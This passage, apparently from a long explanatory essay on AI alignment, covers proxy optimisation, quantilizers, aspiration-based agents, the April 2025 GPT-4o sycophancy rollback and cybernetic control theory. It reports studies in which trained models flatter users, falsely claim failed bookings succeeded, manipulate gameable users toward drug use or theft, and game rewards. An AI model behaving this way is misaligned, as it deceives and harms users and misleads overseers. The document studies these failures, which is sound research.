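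Maier and colleagues use earlier mathematical work on the gap between the proxy and the goal to explain how small errors become harmful. Optimising the proxy continues to help when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps, but it can become useless or start to reduce true value when extreme gaps are more common. They think the harmful case is more likely for general-purpose systems because the gap can grow along every dimension that the proxy does not constrain. They conclude that optimisation needs a principled limit, such as stopping training early or using a smaller network.

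This is an argument about plausibility, and its weakest step is from "the gap can grow" to "extreme gaps are common". The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can measure the relevant distribution, because nobody can write down the goal. The few reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not have extreme errors. Even in the harmful case, the system may remain better than it was before training. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, stricter selection erased the gain but never made the answers worse than the untuned system's. It is also hard to know where to set the limit if nobody can tell where the harm begins.

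### An error that ordinary training produces

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more specific reason for concern. People often choose something for what it leads to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she loves them will keep serving vegetables when it could have looked for healthier ice cream.

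Marklund and colleagues show how much a slight confusion of this kind can matter. In their example, an agent moves between three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability. When an attempt succeeds, the agent moves to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state.

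Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the goal is worth 1,000. An agent that always moves on earns 9.8 per step on average. Now suppose the proxy is 98% the true reward and 2% each state's prospects, meaning the reward a person expects to follow from that state. The stepping stone has excellent prospects, so staying there earns a proxy reward of about 19 per step, while moving on earns only 10. The agent therefore stays forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible. The same happens whenever prospects make up more than about 1.1% of the proxy.

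In every state, this proxy differs from the true reward by less than 2% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. The earlier guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss of up to 39 per step when the best policy earns only 9.8. A limit on the largest error is useful only if the error is small compared with what the agent can achieve.

This error, unlike the spike, can come from a standard training method. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the rewards it contains plus the prospects of its final state. Common reward learning methods are based on the assumption that people count only the rewards in the clip. Given unlimited comparisons between single steps, such a method learns each state's prospects and treats them as that state's reward. In the three-state example, the resulting agent always gets stuck on the stepping stone, provided the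 goal's value exceeds a low threshold (about 1.01 when attempts succeed 1% of the time).

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, but they leave a general proof to future work. They also acknowledge that real learned rewards probably won't be an exact mixture of reward and prospects. Still, of the three papers, theirs gives the best reason to think that a harmful proxy could be likely and not just possible, because it identifies a mistake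 that people's ordinary choices would cause. People could notice the mistake, since anyone watching the game can see an agent standing on a ladder, but correcting that one reward might only send the agent to another promising but unrewarding state.

### Choosing from the top few percent

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure instead of relying only on tests before release. One is the *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised in *New paper* (2015). It works in three steps.

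1. Start from a base distribution over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the value model.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If people would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most 1% of the time, even if the value model ranks it first. The same factor limits expected harm, so with q = 0.1 the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

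Suppose human signallers at the railway junction send both trains straight in 80% of cases, turn only train 2 in 15%, turn only train 1 in 4.99%, and cause a crash in 0.01%. The table shows what a quantilizer does with the faulty value model from before.

| q | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the signallers) | 0.01% | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.891 |
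| 0.001 | 10% | 0.810 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 |

A value model that is catastrophic under full optimisation does better than imitating people when q is between 0.01 and 0.5, but worse when q is 0.001. The best q therefore depends on how rare the disaster is among ordinary actions, which designers may not know.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the guarantee holds. He divides true value into the part the proxy measures and a hidden part, and assumes that, when people act, the hidden part lowers true value by at most k on average. If the proxy never underrates an action, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy value minus k/q, and no other strategy can guarantee more at the same level of risk. In the railway example with q = 0.01, that gives 0.901 − 0.0001/0.01 = 0.891, the figure in the table.

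The guarantee weakens if the proxy can miss benefits as well as harms. For instance, signallers might spend a little time on safety checks that the value model doesn't count, and a quantilizer that ranks actions by speed would drop those checks. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden harms do, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers a guarantee.

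He also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent could raise its score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers did better than the full optimiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be partly because the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one.

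### What quantilizers give up

The limit on probability applies to good actions too. If a brilliant plan would occur to people one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 adopts it at most one time in 10,000. The design therefore suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

Risk also builds up over many decisions. If each decision carries a 1% chance of disaster, a hundred independent decisions carry a 63% chance. People who cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions would have only a 1% chance over the same hundred. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole sequences of decisions and replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward.

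*Quantilization* (2024), a reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-n selection is a closely related practical method. It can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of n, so best-of-100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The safety of best-of-n depends on the untuned model, whose drafts are the base distribution. If that model often writes persuasive falsehoods, a limit of 100 times their usual frequency offers no protection.

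### Aiming for enough

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a value model and favors those with high scores. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues for avoiding such a model altogether. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), the user instead gives the agent several measures and an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable results. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Once the result is acceptable, more fruit or a lower price doesn't count as better.

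The agent first works out a few reference policies and their expected results. If some mixture of these results falls within the aspiration, the agent can meet it by choosing between actions with suitable probabilities. After each step it calculates a new aspiration for the rest of the task, so that the expected total stays within the original range. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the aspiration is achievable and the agent has a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. They also report numerical support for their conjecture that the average preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of measures. This suggests that the method is practical to compute, but it doesn't show that the method protects people from a poor choice of measures.

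A plan can also meet its target on average and still risk unacceptable outcomes. Suppose the family asks its assistant to save an expected €300 a year. In the first section's example, light bill-cutting saved €400 and was worth €180 to the family, while heavy bill-cutting saved €900 but left the family €100 worse off. The assistant could cut lightly with probability 3/4 and otherwise do nothing, or cut heavily with probability 1/3 and otherwise do nothing. Both plans save €300 on average, but the first is worth an average of €135 to the family, while the second leaves it about €33 worse off.

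Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to apply additional safety criteria that steer the agent towards conservative behaviour. A maximiser has no such freedom because it must take the highest-scoring action. But these criteria are heuristics, and the guarantee covers only the measures in the aspiration. If the family never mentions flood cover, the assistant protects it only if one of the heuristics happens to discourage cancelling insurance.

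## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it excessively agreed with users or flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of the failures described so far happened in theory, in simulations or in laboratory tests, but this one reached the public, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

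### What changed in training

OpenAI trains each version of GPT-4o much as it trained InstructGPT, but with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. How these signals are weighted affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch.

The April update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

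Changes that look harmless separately can together make a model more flattering. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, the new ratings signal favours the flattering answer by 2 points, and a change to memory favours it by 1.5. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, and training makes flattery more common.

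### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

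The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because thumbs ratings contributed to the training and were also among the test's measures of success. If training teaches a model to win approval, the model will look better on a test that counts approval.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
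| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its fuller explanation |

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI could establish the dates, the added reward signal and the test results from its own records, but outsiders have to take its word for them. Its explanation of the cause is an inference, which it called an "early assessment". It said that each change may have contributed and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

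OpenAI could have tested the explanation by retraining the model without the ratings signal, but it reported no such experiment and no measurement of how much sycophancy had increased. In a shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the new signal.

OpenAI judged the update worse than the previous version of GPT-4o, which is the baseline here. Its accounts don't show whether the updated model was worse than an untuned model or than having no assistant.

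### A fast loop and a slow one

Users rated answers soon after reading them, and training made highly rated kinds of answer more common. The ratings didn't reflect what happened afterwards. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message to a colleague can rate the reply within seconds, but may need weeks to find out whether it was good advice. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether an answer was useful or only pleasant.

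Complaints, staff review and the rollback formed a slower feedback loop, which took about five days from the start of the release to the return of the old version. This loop included no measure of sycophancy, so before launch OpenAI had only testers' impressions to go on. After launch, OpenAI depended on people noticing a problem, and users who enjoyed being told they were right had little reason to complain. The correction worked because the change was easy to notice and OpenAI could restore the earlier version, but it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

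Most of the changes OpenAI promised would move this slower correction to before launch. It said it would:

- test for sycophancy, and block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

It also promised to change the fast loop by giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

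### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what the fast loop can do when no slower loop corrects it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four settings, in which Llama acted as a therapist, booked tickets, advised on risky choices or discussed politics. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations and repeated three steps until ratings stopped rising.

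1. The model talks to simulated users, and a language model rates its replies from 1 to 10 on their behalf.
2. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. Training makes the model more likely to reply as it did in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to reply as it did in the others.

The original model behaved well in almost every setting, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool always failed and the user couldn't see the failure, so this was also a case of partial observability. The model learned to claim to have made the booking, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. As a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted to hear that.

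Most people probably wouldn't reward such a therapist. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and gave the model notes on each user's personality. The model learned to give harmful replies to the gameable users and appropriate ones to the rest. In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the model could tell the two groups apart by favourite colour alone. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out which users were gameable during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

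An A/B test could make such a model look like an improvement, since a few users would rate it higher and the others would have no reason to rate it lower. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

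Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no real users and that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, including in a model with 27 billion parameters, but not how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers expect paid annotators to be harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them individually. A system that remembers its users has that information, so memory might worsen sycophancy in this way.

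### How flattery affects people and their ratings

Experiments with people support OpenAI's suspicion that ratings favour agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models answered that the poster was not at fault.

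The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the hypothetical dispute, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

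In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward answers that make people less willing to repair their relationships. One reason may be that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

In a later version of the work, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found across three experiments with 2,405 people that even one interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. The 2025 experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They also compared two kinds of AI response, so they don't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more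 certain.

### When the system changes its judge

The participants rated the answers after a conversation that had changed how they saw their own behaviour. This is a difficulty that an assistance game leaves out, because there the person's goal θ stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. In their model, θ is the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. After the system takes action a, the next state of the world s′ and the next state of mind θ′ follow from

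P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each possible θ has its own reward function, R_θ. They call this a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. The same action can be good according to one reward function and bad according to another, so someone has to choose which one counts.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting them and values each showing at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a believer and values each further showing at +100. The table gives the totals over ten steps, assuming that doing nothing is worth 0 to him either way.

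| Preferences used to judge the system | Always shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob had at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Those he has at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Those he has at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

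This complicates OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Looking further ahead can expose delayed harm, as when clickbait raises engagement but later makes readers trust a website less. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two possible reward functions and one irreversible change between them. If the person can be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at each step over a long enough period will cause the change.

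### Earlier or later preferences

One reason to judge a system by people's earlier preferences is that those preferences formed before the system could influence them. But relying on earlier preferences can keep people in views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

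An assistant that serves a person's earlier preferences can still influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. If the assistant follows his original ambition, it changes his preferences and leaves him unhappy at every later step.

The argument for using later preferences is that people learn from experience and often judge better in hindsight. But a system can then succeed by changing the preferences of the person judging it, as it does with Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF close to this option because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

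A compromise is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system. This gives the system no credit for improving those preferences, which is what a tutor or therapist is supposed to do. Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry, because without its help he would have kept his ambition.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, *ParetoUD*, which lets the system influence people only if every reward function they could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. They compare eight such rules and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious, and they doubt that there is a definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without one.

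OpenAI had to take a side in this dispute when it withdrew an update that its test users had liked. It cited its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, OpenAI put one standard ahead of the approval users expressed at the time. That was probably right in this case, but it means the developer decides which of its users' preferences to trust.

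### Limiting how far a system changes people

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and that this isn't always bad. People's short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person and more general values all develop partly through interaction with other people and technology. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem, in which the system improves people's well-being within limits on how it changes them. They propose five requirements.

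- It should not create lasting conflict between people's wants, goals, commitments and values.
- People should still endorse what happened when they look back.
- It should not change their preferences too much.
- It should not increase the factual errors behind their preferences.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Bob might endorse his conversion in hindsight, which would meet the second requirement, but a system that spreads false theories would fail the fourth. Using several requirements avoids relying entirely on either a person's earlier preferences or their later ones.

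For the limit on preference change, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences at time t with what they would be under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B over the whole period.

Suppose an assistant persuades a parent to care less about music lessons, which moves the parent's preferences 0.1 away from the baseline, and they remain at that distance. If the weekly limit δ is 0.2 and the total limit B is 1, the assistant stays within the weekly limit but exceeds the total in the eleventh week, even if it never mentions the lessons again. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the gap from the baseline at any moment, however slowly it developed.

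Lasting improvement also counts as influence under the total limit, so a good tutor would eventually exceed it too. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one instead of with no tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they ran no experiments. To apply the requirements to a chatbot, a developer would first have to measure how its users' preferences change over months, which can't be done with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers.

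## What cybernetics proved about regulators

Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed GPT-4o faster than anyone could find out what effects its advice had. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned about this kind of mismatch in speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His book *Cybernetics* gave its name to the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Researchers in that field later tried to prove how much a regulator must know about what it regulates.

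### Fast machines and slow people

Wiener described checkers programs that had learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He expected that people would often understand such machines only after the machines had finished their tasks. In one of his examples, engineers program a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The unsold stock could bankrupt the owner before they learn that production should have stopped six months earlier.

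A factory's owner may be able to switch it off at any time but not know that it needs switching off. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't sense the body's position and so can't stand up. People therefore need to be able to stop a machine and also to learn in time that they should. If they can't interfere once the machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

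He did not calculate how late is too late. For a thermostat, the calculation is short.

### A thermostat in numbers

Let x(t) be the temperature of a room at step t, y(t) the thermometer's reading and r the *set point*, the temperature the thermostat tries to hold. The thermostat heats or cools in proportion to the measured error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K · (y(t) − r).

K is the *gain*, the number of degrees the thermostat adds or removes for each degree of error. With an accurate thermometer, each step multiplies the distance from the set point r by 1 − K. If K = 0.5 and r = 20, a room at 16 degrees warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If someone opens a window for a moment and the room drops to 14, the same rule brings it back toward 20, so the thermostat needs no information about windows or weather.

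A thermostat needs to push the temperature in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step, but the temperature settles for any gain between 0 and 2, so each correction can be any size less than twice the right one. If an electrician swaps the wires for heating and cooling, the gain becomes negative and every correction makes the error larger.

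Delay lowers the limit on the gain. If each reading is one step old when it reaches the thermostat, the room's temperature settles only if the gain is between 0 and 1. The table shows a room that has been at 16 degrees for some time, with the set point at 20.

| Gain and reading | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5, current reading | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
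| K = 0.5, reading one step old | 16 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 20.5 |
| K = 1.5, current reading | 16 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| K = 1.5, reading one step old | 16 | 22 | 28 | 25 | 13 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the thermostat heats a room that is already too warm because it is still responding to the earlier reading of 16. A delay of two steps lowers the limit on the gain to about 0.62, and a delay of ten steps to about 0.15. An operator who learns of a machine's actions ten steps late can still steer it, but only with small corrections. Slowing the machine down helps for the same reason that a slower system needs fewer reviews of its objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

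### When the sensor is wrong

Now suppose a lamp near the thermometer makes it read 1 degree too high. The thermostat stops acting when the display shows the target of 20 degrees, so the room settles at 19. In general, if the reading is y = x + b, where x is the room temperature and b is the thermometer's error, a target of r leaves the room at r − b. Feedback still corrects for the open window, but the thermometer's full error carries over to the room temperature, and changing the gain doesn't reduce it.

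Random errors in the reading are less harmful. If they are independent from step to step and have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the room's temperature varies around the set point with a standard deviation of 0.58 degrees at a gain of K = 0.5, and 0.23 degrees at K = 0.1. A lower gain averages over more readings, but the room takes longer to recover from an open window.

If human approval guides a system, the evaluator acts as the thermometer. Suppose flattery adds 2 points to every rating on a ten-point scale, and developers adjust a model until its ratings average 8. Its answers are then really worth 6 on average. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) applies cybernetics to people's control over their own goals, and lists bias, coarse measurement and lagging indicators among the ways sensing can fail. The parent's approval of the cheap insurance, a single verdict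 on a whole policy given long before any flood, has all three defects.

Training on ratings differs from a thermostat in several ways. It usually has no set point, because it keeps pushing for higher ratings, so a constant bias in the ratings would do no harm. But the bias in human approval varies from answer to answer, and the system can influence it. A language model can raise its rating with either a better answer or a more flattering one, while an ordinary thermostat can raise its reading only by warming the room.

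A family that distrusts its thermometer can buy another one, but nobody has a separate instrument for measuring true value. A conversation can also change the standards by which a person judges it, much as if a thermostat changed its own set point.

### How many responses a regulator needs

A regulator with an accurate sensor can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety* specifies how many it needs.

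Suppose the room loses between 0 and 7 degrees, in whole numbers, and the eight losses are equally likely. The heater is either off or adds 4 degrees. If the thermostat leaves the heater off for losses of 0 to 3 and switches it on for losses of 4 to 7, the room ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees below its starting temperature, so four outcomes remain. No other rule leaves fewer, because different losses under the same heater setting always lead to different temperatures. With two settings, at most two of the eight losses can therefore lead to the same temperature. Four settings could reduce the outcomes to two, and eight could reduce them to one.

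The law is often expressed in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities carries one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight carries three. A regulator with only two possible responses can remove at most one of those three bits.

The calculation assumes that no response turns different disturbances into the same outcome. A shutter that kept out all the cold would break this assumption, because one response would be enough for all eight losses. Switching an AI system off is a little like closing such a shutter. It can prevent many different future harms at once, but it also ends the useful work and doesn't undo earlier harm. Someone who wants to keep the system working and correct different mistakes in different ways needs more responses than "continue" and "stop".

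Chin and colleagues extend the idea of variety to how often someone can intervene and whether they use the power they have. An overseer who can choose between two responses on three occasions has eight combinations, provided each has a different effect and the choices come before the outcome.

### What information can achieve

To choose the right response, a regulator needs information about the disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), put a limit on how much that information can achieve. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify the state of a system. Their baseline is an open-loop controller, which acts without observing the state. They prove that

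reduction with feedback ≤ largest reduction without feedback + information about the state.

So each bit of information that a controller gathers can reduce uncertainty by at most one bit more than the best open-loop controller would.

In their example, a controller can either leave a two-state system alone or flip it to the other state. Suppose the system is a heating valve that is open or shut with equal probability, and it should be shut. A controller without a sensor can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping the valve leaves the odds even. A controller with a perfect sensor can always shut the valve, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and the valve ends up shut 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, the most that the sensor's information allows.

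But suppose the sensor is always wrong. Its readings still carry a full bit, because anyone who knew about the fault could work out the valve's position. A controller that treats the readings as correct leaves the valve open every time, which also reduces the uncertainty to zero. The bound therefore limits how predictable a controller can make an outcome, but does not show whether the outcome is good.

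The amount of information a controller needs depends on the actions available. A spring that always shuts the valve needs no information. If every available action lets small differences grow, a controller needs a steady supply of information to keep the uncertainty constant. For example, if differences in temperature double at every step, holding the room within a range of 1 degree requires measuring the temperature to within half a degree.

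Human feedback can carry very little information. A thumbs rating provides at most one bit, and only about 0.29 bits if 95% of ratings are thumbs up. Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't apply directly to training, where a system accumulates many ratings. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that use memory, learning or adaptation to future work.

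### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates as well as enough responses. They thought they had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* describes their claim about regulators as a stronger version of requisite variety.

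The two-step proof involves a system in some state S, a regulator that chooses a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both S and R. A regulator counts as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z.

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state with different responses that lead to different outcomes. It could then favour whichever outcome is already more common overall, which would lower the entropy. If 60% of days end at 20 degrees and 40% at 21, for example, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and shifting a tenth of the days from 21 to 20 lowers it to 0.88. An optimal regulator can't allow such an improvement, so all of its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.
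2. If several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, choosing among them at random achieves nothing. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from the system's states to responses. A thermostat, for example, might heat a room when it is cold, cool it when it is hot, and do nothing when it is mild. They call this mapping a model because the regulator's responses correspond to the states of the system. They acknowledge that a more complicated regulator could do just as well without being a model in this sense.

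The proof assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the full state, that the state and response together determine the outcome, and that each state occurs with roughly constant frequency. It also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, although later work found this assumption unnecessary.

### What kind of model?

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a mapping is not what people usually mean by a model. A regulator can count as a model under this definition without representing how the system works. One that copies its input would qualify, however complex the system is, and so would one that gives the same response to every state, if that response keeps the outcome constant.

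Low entropy is also a strange measure of good regulation, because a room that is always at 5 degrees has zero entropy. A commenter makes this point in a discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and adds that an ordinary thermostat holds whatever temperature the user sets "without modelling or learning anything". The post's author replies that the theorem is a toy model, probably useless for most practical control engineering but interesting for studying agents in general.

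To repair the theorem, Wentworth first lets the regulator see only an observation X, from which it may not be able to work out the state S. He also replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, so that some outcomes count as better than others. An observation now matters only through the probabilities it gives to the possible states. If frost on the window and a low reading on an outdoor thermometer imply the same probabilities, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way, as if it had calculated those probabilities first. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a matching result for entropy.

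These results describe a regulator's behaviour but don't establish what happens inside it. A table that pairs each observation with a response could produce the same behaviour without calculating any probabilities.

Wentworth's last repair does apply to what the regulator stores internally. The regulator receives some information early, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it faces. Suppose a family's assistant estimates in the morning how likely the pipes are to freeze that night. A freeze would cause €100 of damage, which insulating the pipes would prevent. If insulation always costs €35, the assistant needs to remember only whether the probability is above 35%. If the price could be anything up to €100 and the assistant learns it only in the evening, it has to remember the probability itself, because at some prices a 30% chance and a 40% chance lead to different decisions.

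Wentworth proves that if such a regulator decides optimally, stores as little as possible, and might face enough different decisions, it must store information equivalent to the full set of probabilities. That information is a model in a more ordinary sense, but it is still a model of whatever affects the regulator's own measure of success. If that measure is approval, the theorem gives a reason to expect the regulator to accurately model what wins approval, which may differ from what people value.

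In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call a regulator good if, from at least some starting conditions, the system always stays within acceptable states. They prove that an observer can interpret every such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives sensor readings.

Suppose a heater raises a room's temperature by 1 degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. A simple thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21 and leaves it unchanged at 20. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the belief is correct at the start, it is correct at every later step.

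Virgo and colleagues stress that these beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the device. Some of them are trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, because it keeps a system in an acceptable state, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

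### A copy of the disturbance

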